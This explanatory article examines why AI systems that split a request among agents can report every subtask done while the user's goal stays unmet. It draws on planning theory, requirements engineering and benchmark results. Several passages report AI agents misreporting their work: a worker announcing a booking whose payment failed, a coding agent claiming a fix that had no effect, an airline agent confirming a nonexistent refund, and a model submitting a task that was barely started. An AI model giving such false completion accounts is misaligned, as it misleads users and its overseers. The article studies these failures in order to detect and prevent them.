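# When every subtask is finished and the goal is not met: completion failures in hierarchical and multi-agent AI systems

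## What does it mean for every subtask to be finished and the goal unmet?

A completion failure is a run of an AI system in which every subtask counts as done but the user does not have what they asked for. It arises in systems that divide a request among separate AI agents and treat it as fulfilled once every agent reports that it has finished.

These systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text that continues it. A model becomes an agent when ordinary program code carries out requests the model writes, such as to search the web, open a file or charge a card. Each of these actions is a tool call. The code adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM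 Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's components: instructions that set its starting state, a conversation record that serves as its current state, and the ability to act on an environment through tools.

The harness is the program code around the model. According to *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), it assembles the model's context, executes tool calls and decides which of them take effect. The context is all the input the model has at one moment, including its instructions, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. It has a size limit and fills up as the work goes on. An agent cannot take account of a fact that never reaches its context, however capable the model is.

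### Why systems divide work

Developers use several agents in large part because context is limited. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, documentation for developers who build on Claude, lists context isolation first among the benefits, since an agent with its own conversation can read dozens of files without adding that material to the main one. Agents can also work in parallel, so independent pieces of work take only as long as the slowest one. Each agent can have its own specialised instructions, and a developer can restrict its tools, for instance by letting a document reviewer read files but not change them.

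The gains from using several agents can be large when the work splits cleanly. In its 2025 post, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the S&P 500's information technology companies, which can be split into smaller searches. Anthropic ran this test itself, with models it has since replaced. Part of the advantage probably comes from using more tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. On a public test of hard-to-find facts, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many.

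Dividing a task works less well when its steps depend closely on one another. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared existing multi-agent methods with a single agent on four sets of long tasks. The multi-agent methods all did worse on command-line work and on writing whole software repositories, but most did better on research reports and everyday assistant tasks. Many real requests fall somewhere in between, with parts that look independent but have one or two dependencies that are easy to miss.

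### From request to answer

Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which a central model, the orchestrator, works out the subtasks for each new request, delegates them and combines the results. The user's request is the parent goal. A subtask is a piece of work toward that goal that the orchestrator assigns to one agent, called a worker (or "sub-agent").

The cycle has six steps. The orchestrator divides the parent goal into subtasks and writes a brief for each worker. According to Anthropic, each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Each worker carries out its subtask in its own loop of tool calls, then returns a completion report, a statement that the subtask is done, usually with the result. The orchestrator then merges the results and answers the user.

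Anthropic's own research product works this way, with some additions. The lead agent saves its plan to memory outside its context, so the plan survives if the context overflows. It creates workers that search the web separately, reads what they return, and decides whether to create more. Once the lead agent has enough information, another agent adds citations to the report, which then goes to the user.

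A handoff is any point where one agent's result passes to another agent, and the information passed in each direction is limited. In the developer kit that Anthropic documents, a worker normally starts without the parent's conversation. It has only its brief, standing project instructions and tool definitions, so the brief must include any decision or file path the worker needs. The orchestrator then receives only the worker's final message, not its tool calls or their results. (A developer can let the orchestrator start a copy of itself that keeps the whole conversation so far, but the copy also returns only its final message.) This keeps the orchestrator's context small, which was the purpose of dividing the work, but it also means the orchestrator has only the worker's report to judge the work by unless it checks the work itself.

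### A trip for under $3,000

Suppose a user asks for a flight, a hotel and a meeting room for a business trip, for no more than $3,000 in total. The orchestrator gives each booking to one worker and tells each worker to stay under $1,200. A subtask then counts as done when its worker has made the right kind of booking for less than $1,200. We call this test the local criterion.

| Subtask | Local criterion | Completion report | Actual state |
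|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | A flight under $1,200 | Done, $1,100 | Valid ticket; lands at 23:30 |
| Hotel | A hotel room under $1,200 | Done, $1,050 | Valid reservation; front desk closes at 22:00 |
| Meeting room | A meeting room under $1,200 | Done, $950 | Payment failed; no reservation |

All three workers report success and every reported price is below $1,200. The orchestrator tells the user that the trip is ready. But the prices sum to $3,100, the traveller will land an hour and a half after the hotel desk closes, and there is nowhere to hold the meeting. Any one of these three failures would have left the goal unmet.

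### The false completion report

The meeting room is the simplest case because the subtask itself failed, although the worker reported success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims by an agent about its own actions and results. The word "unsupported" usefully extends the definition to claims that happen to be true. If the worker had announced the booking without reading the payment service's response, the claim would have been unsupported even if the payment had gone through.

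Such reports often accompany real work. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examine, a developer complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit it described, but the edit had no effect because the routine that was supposed to create the tables discarded every block of database commands, since each began with a comment. Precise detail doesn't show that a report is true, either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline service agent that confirmed a changed reservation and a refund of $686, neither of which appeared in the database.

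### Criteria that do not add up to the goal

Now suppose the payment had gone through and all three reports were true. The trip would still cost $100 too much. No worker did anything wrong, since each kept to its $1,200 limit, but three such limits allow a total of nearly $3,600.

The $3,000 cap is a global constraint, a requirement on the combined result that no single subtask can satisfy or check alone. The hotel worker cannot tell whether $1,050 is too much without the other two prices, and its brief contained neither those prices nor the cap. Limits for each booking that summed to $3,000 or less would have kept the total within the cap. This is one instance of a general condition under which finished subtasks guarantee the goal. Omitting a subtask has the same effect as setting its limit badly. If the orchestrator had left the meeting room out of its plan, the other two workers would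 have reported good bookings and the goal would still not have been met.

This fault existed before any worker began. Anyone could have found it by comparing the three briefs with the original request and doing some simple arithmetic.

### Parts that are right singly and do not fit

Even if we also ignore the money, the flight and the hotel are each good choices that don't work together, because a traveller who lands at 23:30 cannot check in at a desk that closed at 22:00. The hotel would have been fine with a flight that landed at 18:00, and the late flight would have been fine with a hotel that keeps its desk open all night. The conflict arose only when two workers chose this pair without having each other's results.

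This fault and the budget fault are not fully distinct. A more careful brief could have told the hotel worker to find a front desk that stays open past midnight, which would have made the arrival time part of a local criterion. Heng treats a broken shared budget and a set of mismatched parts as forms of one problem, in which each step is valid locally but the combined result is not. His opening example is a team of three agents sharing 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for every run it used, but the team used about three times the allowance. It is still useful to separate the two faults because they can be detected at different times. Adding up the amounts in the briefs exposes the budget fault before any work starts, whereas the clash between flight and hotel shows up only in the results, or in a message from one worker to the other while both are still choosing.

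One fault can also hide another. Because the room payment failed, the card statement for the trip shows only $2,150, well within the cap. A user reading it would conclude that the trip had stayed within budget. It goes over when someone notices the missing room and pays the $950 for it.

### Where the missing check comes in

Because nobody checked the trip, all three faults reached the traveller, but the missing check did not cause them. Even with a check, the payment would have failed, the price would have been $100 higher, and the hotel desk would have closed early.

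Two kinds of check could have caught these faults. A handoff check tests one subtask's result before anything else uses it. Checking the venue's booking record would have exposed the missing room, but handoff checks would have passed the flight and the hotel because each was in order by itself. An end-to-end check tests the merged result against the parent goal, and it can find all three faults if it uses the right information. Adding up the reported prices reveals the overspend, and comparing the arrival time with the desk hours reveals the locked hotel if the reports include both facts. Finding the failed payment requires querying the booking system or the card account, because the reports don't show it.

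A check that tests the wrong thing is therefore not much better than no check. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program from ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, and went through the system's review phases. But it was unusable, because nothing in the process had tested it against the rules of chess. Developers often assign checking to a reviewer, an agent that judges work it did not do. A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of failing results that it approves.

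### Runs that stop openly, and agents that work alone

Many runs that end with work undone are not completion failures. If the room worker had reported that the card was declined and no reservation existed, the goal would still have been unmet, but the orchestrator could have tried another card or venue, and if that failed, the traveller would at least have known. Yang and colleagues distinguish the state of the work from the accuracy of the account, since an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or a successful one wrongly.

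Advani classifies failed runs by the same distinction. He calls a failed run a "false success" if the agent claims in its final message that an action was completed, and an "honest failure" if the agent acknowledges that it could not finish or hands the customer to a human. About a fifth of the failed customer-service runs he examined did not fit either category cleanly, because the closing message contained both kinds of language or neither.

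The harness can flag some interruptions without relying on the model's own account. In Anthropic's developer kit, when a worker reaches its turn limit, the harness returns its output marked as partial. If a service error cuts the worker short, the harness never returns the error as a result. These measures don't help with the room worker, which ended normally and wrote that it had succeeded.

A single agent can fail in the same way if it divides a goal into subtasks and then treats its own completed list as proof that the goal is met. Anthropic has described an experiment in which one agent turned a product specification into a task list and a coding agent then implemented the features one at a time. Such a list can omit something the specification required, and features that each work can interfere with each other. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) had single agents carry out long chains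 of linked business tasks, and found cases in which a script ran successfully but a later step rejected its output for breaking a business rule. A single agent booking the trip would probably still have the 23:30 arrival in its context when it chose a hotel, an advantage over the three workers. It would still have to compare that time with the desk hours, however, and a list item that reads "book hotel under $1,200" gives it no reason to.

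## When do finished subtasks guarantee the goal?

Finishing every subtask guarantees the goal only if three conditions hold. First, the completion reports must be true. Second, the local criteria must all be met at the same time after the merge. Third, those criteria, combined with facts about the domain, must imply the parent goal. The false report about the meeting room broke the first condition. The overspend and the locked hotel broke the third, because three bookings under $1,200 each do not imply that the trip costs less than $3,000 or that a traveler who lands at 23:30 can get into the hotel. No finished subtask in that example was later undone, which would have broken the second condition, but this also happens, and researchers in automated planning were already studying the problem in the early 1970s.

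### Subgoals that imply the goal

Requirements engineering, which works out what a system must do before anyone builds it, has an exact version of the implication condition. KAOS, one of its methods, divides a high-level goal into subgoals until a single agent (a program, a device or a person) can take responsibility for each. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* gives three tests for a correct division. In these tests, G is the parent goal, SG1 to SGn are the subgoals, Dom is the set of known facts about the domain, ⊨ means "implies" and ⊭ means "does not imply".

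- Completeness: {SG1, …, SGn, Dom} ⊨ G. Whenever the subgoals and the domain facts are all true, the goal is true as well.
- Consistency: {SG1, …, SGn, Dom} ⊭ false. The subgoals and the domain facts can all be true together.
- Minimality: take away any one subgoal, and the rest no longer imply G.

The trip fails on completeness, which can be shown with a counterexample, a situation in which every subgoal is true and the goal is false. The trip's actual prices are one counterexample, and its late flight combined with its early-closing hotel desk is another. Van Lamsweerde describes how to automate the search with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The engineer gives it the subgoals, the domain facts and the negation of the goal. Any solution it finds is a counterexample and often suggests the missing subgoal. If it finds none, the subgoals may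 still be incomplete, because the solver only searches event sequences up to a length the engineer has set.

Consistency matters because contradictory statements imply every other statement. If the briefs required one hotel to be both at the airport and next door to a downtown office, they would pass the completeness test for any goal. Minimality only prevents waste, such as a worker hiring a car that nobody needs.

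Proving completeness separately for every division is slow, so Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, proposed a catalogue of patterns with proofs that engineers can reuse. A common pattern introduces a milestone, M. If C always leads to M, and M always leads to T, then C always leads to T. Van Lamsweerde applies it to an ambulance service that must reach an incident within 14 minutes of the report, with the allocation of an ambulance and then its departure as milestones. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde require the service to mobilise, within 3 minutes, an ambulance that can arrive in 11. These limits add up to 14 minutes, so the time is divided correctly, as the travel budget should have been. The guarantee still depends on the ambulance actually arriving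 in 11 minutes, and van Lamsweerde's list of obstacles includes traffic jams, breakdowns and crews that get lost.

Letier and van Lamsweerde give a clearer example of a false domain assumption. An aircraft should enable reverse thrust once it is moving on the runway, but the autopilot cannot detect that directly, so they divide the goal into two subgoals: a sensor must emit pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the autopilot must enable reverse thrust whenever it receives pulses. These subgoals guarantee the goal if the aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning. As they point out, however, an aircraft can aquaplane on a wet runway, moving without its wheels turning. The sensor and autopilot then both meet their subgoals, but reverse thrust stays off.

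Their main result concerns which agents can take which subgoals. An agent cannot fully realise a goal that depends on something it cannot monitor or constrains something it does not control. For example, a worker with no access to the flight cannot fully realise the goal "Book a hotel whose desk is open when the traveller arrives". The only other obstacles are that the goal may depend on future events, that outside circumstances may make it impossible (no hotel under $1,200 has a room), or that it may have no deadline, so the agent can postpone it forever without violating it.

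This approach applies to goals that a run either satisfies or violates. Van Lamsweerde calls a request for a convenient hotel or a well-written report a soft goal. People can use a soft goal to compare outcomes, but it doesn't define success or failure, so no set of subtasks can guarantee it until someone replaces it with a testable requirement.

### Subgoals that undo each other

The classic example of results that do not last is the Sussman anomaly. It is named after Gerald Sussman, whose doctoral thesis (Sussman, 1973) presented HACKER, a program that improved at solving problems through practice. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner may move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on it.

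The obvious division has two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". It passes all three KAOS tests as a description of the final tower. The trouble starts when a planner achieves one subgoal and then the other. Tate (1974), in *Interacting Goals*, gives the plan that STRIPS, another planner of the period, produces:

| Move | Blocks afterwards | A on B? | B on C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C on A; B on the table | No | No |
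| 1. Take C off A | All three on the table | No | No |
| 2. Put A on B | A on B; C on the table | Yes | No |
| 3. Take A off B | All three on the table | No | No |
| 4. Put B on C | B on C; A on the table | No | Yes |
| 5. Put A on B | A on B, B on C | Yes | Yes |

Move 3 undoes the first subgoal, "A on B", because B cannot move with A on top of it. STRIPS recovers by achieving that subgoal again. Two workers with one subgoal each would have stopped after move 4 with the tower unfinished, even though one would have truthfully reported success after move 2 and the other after move 4.

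Reversing the order is worse. The planner puts B on C while C is still on A. To free A, it must take off B and then C, so when A is on B, B is no longer on C. If the planner repairs this as before, it needs seven moves in total. Tate describes a safeguard in HACKER that recorded achieved goals and checked for actions that violated them. When HACKER detected that "A on B" no longer held, it tried the other order, which also breaks a protected goal.

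Three moves are enough: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first move is a step towards "A on B", the second achieves "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". Making a self-contained plan for each subgoal and running one after the other cannot produce this sequence.

Tate (1975), in *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver*, gave the name "interaction problems" to the whole class of problems in which someone joins plans for separate goals end to end, hoping to achieve them all. His examples include swapping the values of two computer registers. Copying X into Y destroys the old value of Y, which the other half of the swap needs, and repeating the steps can't recover it unless the program saved it first. By contrast, a planner can move a block back, and it can undo a booking until the cancellation deadline.

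In the logic used in KAOS, the fault is that "A is on B at some time" and "B is on C at some time" do not together imply that both are true at the same time. A completion report is evidence only that the criterion held at one time, when the worker stopped. A sound division of the goal needs a stronger subgoal, such as "A gets onto B and stays there until the tower is finished". That subgoal rules out putting A on B before B is on C, so the planner must use the three-move solution. Van Lamsweerde's ambulance model has a goal of this type, that a mobilised ambulance must stay mobilised until it reaches the scene.

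Researchers also designed planners to avoid fixing the order of actions too early. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) represents a plan as a partial ordering, leaving two actions unordered until there is a reason to order them. *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (Waldinger, 1981) makes a plan for one goal and then modifies it to achieve the next. Both methods need access to the steps of the plans as well as their results. An orchestrator that receives only each worker's final message lacks access to those steps.

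### What a hierarchical plan guarantees

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is the planning method closest to an orchestrator with workers. It grew out of early systems such as NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), which is described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975). An HTN planner starts from a task and a library of methods, each of which divides one kind of task into subtasks with constraints on their order. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only basic actions remain, and it checks that each action is possible in the state produced by the earlier ones.

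If the planner succeeds, the plan follows a division that the library allows, and it is executable if the planner's model of the world is right. It may still not achieve the purpose of the parent task. In basic HTN planning, a parent task has no stated outcome of its own. Performing it means performing one of its methods, so whether it achieves its purpose depends on the method somebody wrote for it. For example, the first four moves in the table are a valid HTN plan for the tasks "put A on B" and then "put B on C".

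Designers can close this gap by adding a condition on the final state, or by forbidding later actions from undoing what earlier ones achieved. The planner then checks something close to completeness, though only within its model. An orchestrator built on a language model usually provides less assurance, because it invents a new method for each request and the workers begin without proof that the method is sound.

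### Dividing a budget

The original limits of $1,200 each allow a total of almost $3,600, which is over the $3,000 cap. If every combination of three prices up to $1,200 were equally likely, only 1 in 48 would exceed the cap. A developer who tested these briefs on random prices might well conclude that they worked. But workers would probably exceed the cap more often than that, because the total is too high whenever the prices average more than $1,000, and workers allowed to spend $1,200 have little reason to stay far below it.

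Three quotas of $1,000 guarantee the cap, whatever the workers choose within them. But they also rule out a flight at $1,100, a hotel at $1,050 and a room at $850, which total exactly $3,000. By the same crude count, the quotas allow only two-ninths of the price combinations the user could afford. Unequal quotas would suit this trip better if the orchestrator knew roughly what each booking cost, but no fixed set of three quotas allows a larger share of the combinations.

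The trade-off arises when each worker checks only its own price, because any permitted flight can then be combined with any permitted hotel and any permitted room. But the budget is shared, so a more expensive flight leaves less for the hotel. Any set of separate price limits therefore either allows some trips that are too expensive or rules out some that are affordable.

Heng proves the corresponding result for agents that spend from a shared budget. When 10 units are available and nothing has been spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. His two main remedies are quotas that sum to the budget and a ledger that checks the running total before each purchase takes effect. With quotas, one agent can't use what another has left over. The ledger accepts the $1,100, $1,050 and $850 split, but it makes every worker depend on a shared record. In his experiments, both remedies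 prevented overspending, while showing agents the live total mostly did not.

### Forecasts that cannot all be right

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an if-and-only-if version of the box argument for agents that forecast probabilities. Like Heng's paper, it is a recent single-author preprint, though preliminary versions were listed for three workshops at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The theorem is easier to trust than the paper's experiments because it rests largely on classical mathematics.

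A set of forecasts is coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. If one component forecasts a 0.6 chance of a Republican win and another forecasts a 0.6 chance of a Democratic win, each forecast is coherent on its own, but the two add up to 1.2, which no probability distribution allows. Kotawala assumes that each question belongs to exactly one component and that the system simply collects the components' answers. Let M⊠ be the set of combined forecasts that satisfy every component's own constraints, and M* the set that also satisfies the constraints linking different components. Coherent components guarantee a coherent whole for all possible inputs if and only if M* = M⊠, meaning that the linking constraints rule out nothing that the components' own constraints allow.

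The condition is necessary because, if M* is smaller than M⊠, some combination lies in M⊠ but outside M*. Assigning each component its part of that combination makes every component coherent but leaves the whole incoherent. Choosing three prices below $1,200 that sum to $3,100 works the same way.

One of Kotawala's examples asks which kind of company will have the largest US AI start-up IPO of 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Four specialists each estimated the probability of one answer without knowing that the four answers covered every possibility. Their estimates summed to 2.50 instead of 1. Kotawala measures this failure by the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, which was 0.749 here. A system can compute this distance while it runs.

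The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. Kotawala tested four language models on 1,876 groups of linked questions and found such failures in 33% to 94% of the groups. Averaging would avoid the problem if every component answered every question coherently, because the average would then be coherent too. But four components would do four times the work, and they would no longer be dividing it. The method also needs someone to state the links explicitly, so for the trip, someone must already have noticed that landing times and desk hours have to match.

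### What a worker can get right without the missing fact

Heng asks what an agent can guarantee from the information in its context. Let x be a possible state of the world, C(x) the set of valid actions in that state, and y what the agent observes. Several states can produce the same y. Heng proves that a policy that always chooses a valid action exists if and only if, for every y, all the states that can produce y share at least one valid action. A fixed policy does the same thing whenever it observes y, so that action has to be valid in every state that can produce y.

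The hotel worker does not know when the flight lands. If a hotel with an all-night desk is available for under $1,200, booking it is valid whether the traveller lands at 18:00 or at 23:30. The worker can therefore guarantee a good result without knowing the landing time, as long as its brief makes clear that a late arrival is possible. Suppose instead that the city has two airports and the worker does not know which one the flight uses. If the user wants a hotel within walking distance of the right airport, no hotel is valid in both cases. Choosing at random helps a little, but if no two of k indistinguishable states share a valid action, a policy can guarantee success with probability at most 1/k, which is one half here. Heng's bound is for the worst case, so a worker that knows most flights use the larger airport may be right far more than half the time and still have no guarantee.

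Heng also shows that agents who only exchange messages about information they already have cannot learn anything that their combined observations did not contain. This limit did not cause the trip to fail. The flight worker had the landing time and the hotel worker could look up the desk hours, so one message would have been enough. Heng classes such cases as protocol failures, since the theorem applies only when the missing fact is in no agent's context.

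### When checks between pairs are enough

Even when the team has all the facts among its members, the parts may not fit together. Comparing the results two at a time is a natural safeguard that would miss the trip's budget overrun, because every pair is well under the cap. Flight and hotel come to $2,150, flight and room to $2,050, and hotel and room to $2,000.

When agents do share constraints, whether their finished subtasks guarantee the goal depends on who shares what with whom. Suppose we draw a line between every two agents that hold some of the same information. If the lines form a tree, with no closed loops, then results that agree in pairs are consistent as a whole. If there is a loop, they may not be. (The formal condition is a little more permissive than this picture.) Heng's preprint takes this theorem from much older database research by Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis. A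 planner that hands work to a coder, who hands it to a tester, forms a tree. So does a team in which everyone deals only with an orchestrator, provided the orchestrator holds all the shared information. Three teams that each share an interface with the other two form a loop.

In the smallest contradiction of this sort, three agents each have one yes-or-no value. A must equal B, B must equal C, and A must differ from C. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. Checking larger groups does not solve the problem in general, because for any group size Heng can construct a longer loop whose contradiction appears only when all of its constraints are checked together.

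Heng's more practical example is a steel beam. A design agent converts its length from metres to millimetres. A fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4. A cost agent correctly converts inches back to metres. One metre becomes 1,000 millimetres, then 40 inches, then 1.016 metres. A check that converts the 40 inches back with the same wrong factor gets 1,000 millimetres and passes. The error appears only when the length is converted around the whole loop and compared with the original. Heng proves that a network of reversible conversions is consistent exactly when every loop returns the value it started with, and that one check per independent loop is enough. The beam's three agents and three connections form one loop, so one check is enough.

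Pairwise checks can still catch a contradiction in a loop if agents commit to actual values before comparing them. With A, B and C, one of the three comparisons then has to fail. The contradiction goes undetected when the agents compare only what each considers possible. Heng observes that agents usually exchange plans and constraints, which amounts to this weaker comparison.

All these results assume that the model of the task includes everything that matters. In one of Heng's examples, every agent has recorded a budget of $10,000, but a later instruction that nobody entered into the system cut it to $5,000. The agents agree with one another on every point and can still spend twice the actual budget.

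## How well does success on the parts predict success on the whole?

If a goal needs 20 parts, each part succeeds 95% of the time, and the parts fail independently, then all 20 succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 parts, the probability falls to about 0.6%. For a 20-part job to succeed 95% of the time, each part would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. A developer who sees 19 out of every 20 subtasks pass may therefore have a system that fails most requests.

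Parts rarely fail independently, though, and their individual success rates only set limits on the success rate of the whole. If 20 parts each succeed 95% of the time, the whole can succeed anywhere from 0 to 95% of the time. It reaches 95% if all the failures fall in the same runs, for example because an expired password stops every worker in one run out of 20. It drops to 0 if exactly one part fails in every run, which could happen if the workers share a budget that always runs out with one part unfinished. In general, a shared cause of failure raises the success rate above the 36% expected if parts fail independently, and competition for money or time lowers it. If a common fault breaks every part in 4% of runs, and independent errors account for the rest of each part's 5% failure rate, the whole succeeds about 78% of the time.

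Parts can also form a chain in which each one needs the result of the one before. If each of 20 parts has a 95% chance of success once the previous part has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 36% of the time. This calculation doesn't assume that the parts are independent. Because a failure also prevents every later part from succeeding, runs complete only 61% of their parts on average. If the parts didn't need each other's results and each succeeded independently 95% of the time, the whole would still succeed 36% of the time, but the average part score would be 95%.

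This arithmetic gives only the chance that every part succeeds. The chance of meeting the goal is that figure multiplied by the chance that the system meets the goal when every part has succeeded. This second factor is below 1 whenever every part can meet its own criteria without the system meeting the goal. Estimating the two factors separately requires a benchmark that scores both the parts and the whole.

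### Seven simulated businesses

SkillHorizon, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, does this for 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business environments: finance, field maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research reviews, documentation and manufacturing. A generator builds each task by linking pieces of business work. One piece may need another's output, several may share a resource such as a repair crew, and in some tasks a later change makes finished work invalid. A rule-based program first completes every task with the same tools the models will use, proving that it is possible. The number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results determines the task's size band, from "64K" (up to about 65,000 tokens) to "1M" (roughly 524,000 to 1.05 million).

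Five models attempted every task, for 5,250 runs in all. After each run, programs inspected the final state of the simulated business and calculated two scores. The first, local-goal completion, is the share of a task's local goals that are satisfied. The second, task success, requires all of the local goals and some further conditions on the task as a whole. In logistics, for example, each local goal is an accepted passenger booking, but the full task also includes cargo and freight deliveries.

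Each run used a single agent, so the benchmark measures how well completing the parts leads to completing the whole task. It doesn't cover coordination failures between agents, such as an orchestrator writing a bad brief or a worker sending it a false report.

| Model | Local goals met, 64K | Tasks succeeded, 64K | Local goals met, 1M | Tasks succeeded, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 90.0% | 73.4% | 52.4% |
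| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 82.9% | 48.9% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 74.8% | 56.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 78.6% | 21.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 51.4% | 34.1% | 1.9% |
| Average | 90.4% | 75.5% | 46.8% | 22.3% |

Between the smallest and largest tasks, local-goal completion roughly halved, while task success fell by about 70%. The contrast was sharpest for GPT-5.6 Sol in the finance environment, where local-goal completion fell only from 93.7% to 85.8% but task success fell from 66.7% to zero. Most of that drop in task success had occurred by 128K, where the model still met 91.0% of local goals but succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks. At 256K, it met 90.4% of local goals and succeeded on no tasks.

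The structure of the finance tasks explains much of this. Each local goal is to process one package of financial records correctly. The packages are grouped into stages, and a stage closes only when all its packages and the closure of the previous stage are up to date. The final release requires every stage to be closed, so one bad package can block it. Larger tasks also have more packages, with 24 to 64 in the smallest and 480 to 1,152 in the largest. At 85.8% completion, a task with 480 packages still has about 68 missing or wrong.

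The harness mattered at least as much as the model here. When Liu and colleagues reran 50 of the finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, success rose from 18% to 84%. The rerun changed the tool interface, the route to the model and the handling of long contexts together, so it doesn't show which change helped. But the improvement does mean that the zero reflects one combination of model and harness, not a limit of GPT-5.6 Sol.

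### The same average with a different outcome

Of the tasks in SkillHorizon, the logistics ones are most like the business trip. Agents arrange journeys of several legs, with shared ground transfers, baggage and limited capacity. On the smallest of these tasks, which have 16 bookings each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 77.5% of local goals and GPT-5.6 Sol met 75.0%, yet DeepSeek succeeded on 76.7% of the tasks and GPT on 23.3%. If bookings failed independently at these rates, DeepSeek would have completed all 16 in about 2% of runs and GPT in about 1%.

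DeepSeek finished 23 of its 30 runs completely, so the other seven met less than 4% of their local goals on average. GPT finished seven, and its other 23 runs met about two-thirds. DeepSeek's pattern is better for a user because more trips get booked and a run with almost nothing done is easier to spot than one that is two-thirds done.

A model can even complete a larger share of subtasks than another model yet succeed on fewer whole tasks. In the largest finance tasks, GPT had the highest local completion rate, at 85.8%, but succeeded on none of the 30 tasks. DeepSeek was second at 85.0% and succeeded on two. Grok met only 55.8% of local goals but succeeded on six. The counts are small, but they show that ranking models by the share of subtasks they finish can put a less successful model first.

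### Nearly all the parts and all the parts

A run that meets 90% of its local goals is still unfinished, so its failure is no evidence that finished parts can miss the goal. Liu and colleagues looked at how often runs succeeded once they had reached a given level of local completion:

| Local goals met | Success at 64K | Success at 256K | Success at 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 92.1% | 80.2% | 65.7% |
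| At least 90% | 95.3% | 87.3% | 71.6% |
| All | 99.7% | 100% | 96.3% |

Only 11 of the 5,250 runs met every local goal and still failed, two in finance and nine in field maintenance. Another 2,424 runs succeeded, so about 99.5% of the runs that met every local goal also met the overall goal. In the nine maintenance runs, every device was repaired and passed its tests, but the whole task also required that the services depending on the devices work, the isolated sections be reopened and the resources be accounted for.

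This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the benchmark's local criteria are unusually demanding. For example, a documentation page counts as done only if it is accepted, published and correctly recorded in a tracker, using current versions of the pages it depends on. The test for each part therefore already covers much of what could go wrong between parts. Programs also check the real state at the end, so false claims earn no credit, and in most environments neither do results that later work has made invalid. A criterion such as "a hotel under $1,200", judged by a worker's own report, is much looser. The 99.5% figure applies when the conditions for a guarantee are nearly met, and is little evidence of how often ordinary briefs meet them.

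Many failed runs were also far from complete. Of the failed final answers that agents submitted for the largest tasks, 54.0% came from runs that had met less than a quarter of the local goals and used less than half of their allowed tool calls. At 64K the figure was 2.4%. In one documentation task, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 11 of 81 pages, used 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls and submitted. When the harness prompted it to confirm, it submitted again. The instructions told agents to state accurately what remained unfinished, but neither score takes those statements into account. Some of these agents may therefore have disclosed that their work was unfinished, in which case their runs were incomplete but were not completion failures.

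### Outputs that are correct until something uses them

The social media tasks show how a part can pass its own test but fail at the next step. Agents run supplied scripts to calculate values for a planned post, such as how heavily recent campaigns have reached an audience, and then submit the values to another business operation. Liu and colleagues found 24,713 submissions whose values matched the output of a script that had run successfully. The receiving operation rejected 3,387 of them. The average rejection rate per run rose from 3.4% in the smallest tasks to 16.5% in the largest.

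The scripts use only the inputs an agent gives them, so their arithmetic can be right even when an input is incomplete or old. Most rejections were about the earlier posts that a submission had to list as sources, or about the current load on an audience. That load decays over time, so a figure could be correct when the script calculated it but out of date when the agent submitted it.

As tasks grow, memory limits probably make it harder for agents to use the results of earlier subtasks. When an agent's context filled up, the harness replaced older conversation with a summary. Across all seven environments, goals that needed earlier results passed their first check 84.5% of the time if those results were still in the context, and 77.2% if a summary had replaced them. The agents could look the results up again, and after further attempts the gap shrank to about two percentage points. The two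 groups of goals may have differed in difficulty, so losing results from the context may not explain the whole gap.

The rise to 16.5% comes from only one environment. In manufacturing, the next operation accepted 1,494 of 1,495 matching outputs. A rejection didn't usually make the task fail either, because the agent could see it and try again. Grok still succeeded on 93.3% of the largest social media tasks. The receiving operation was in effect checking the handoff. If it had accepted every input, the same outdated values would have ended up in the finished campaign.

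### Tests passed and programs finished

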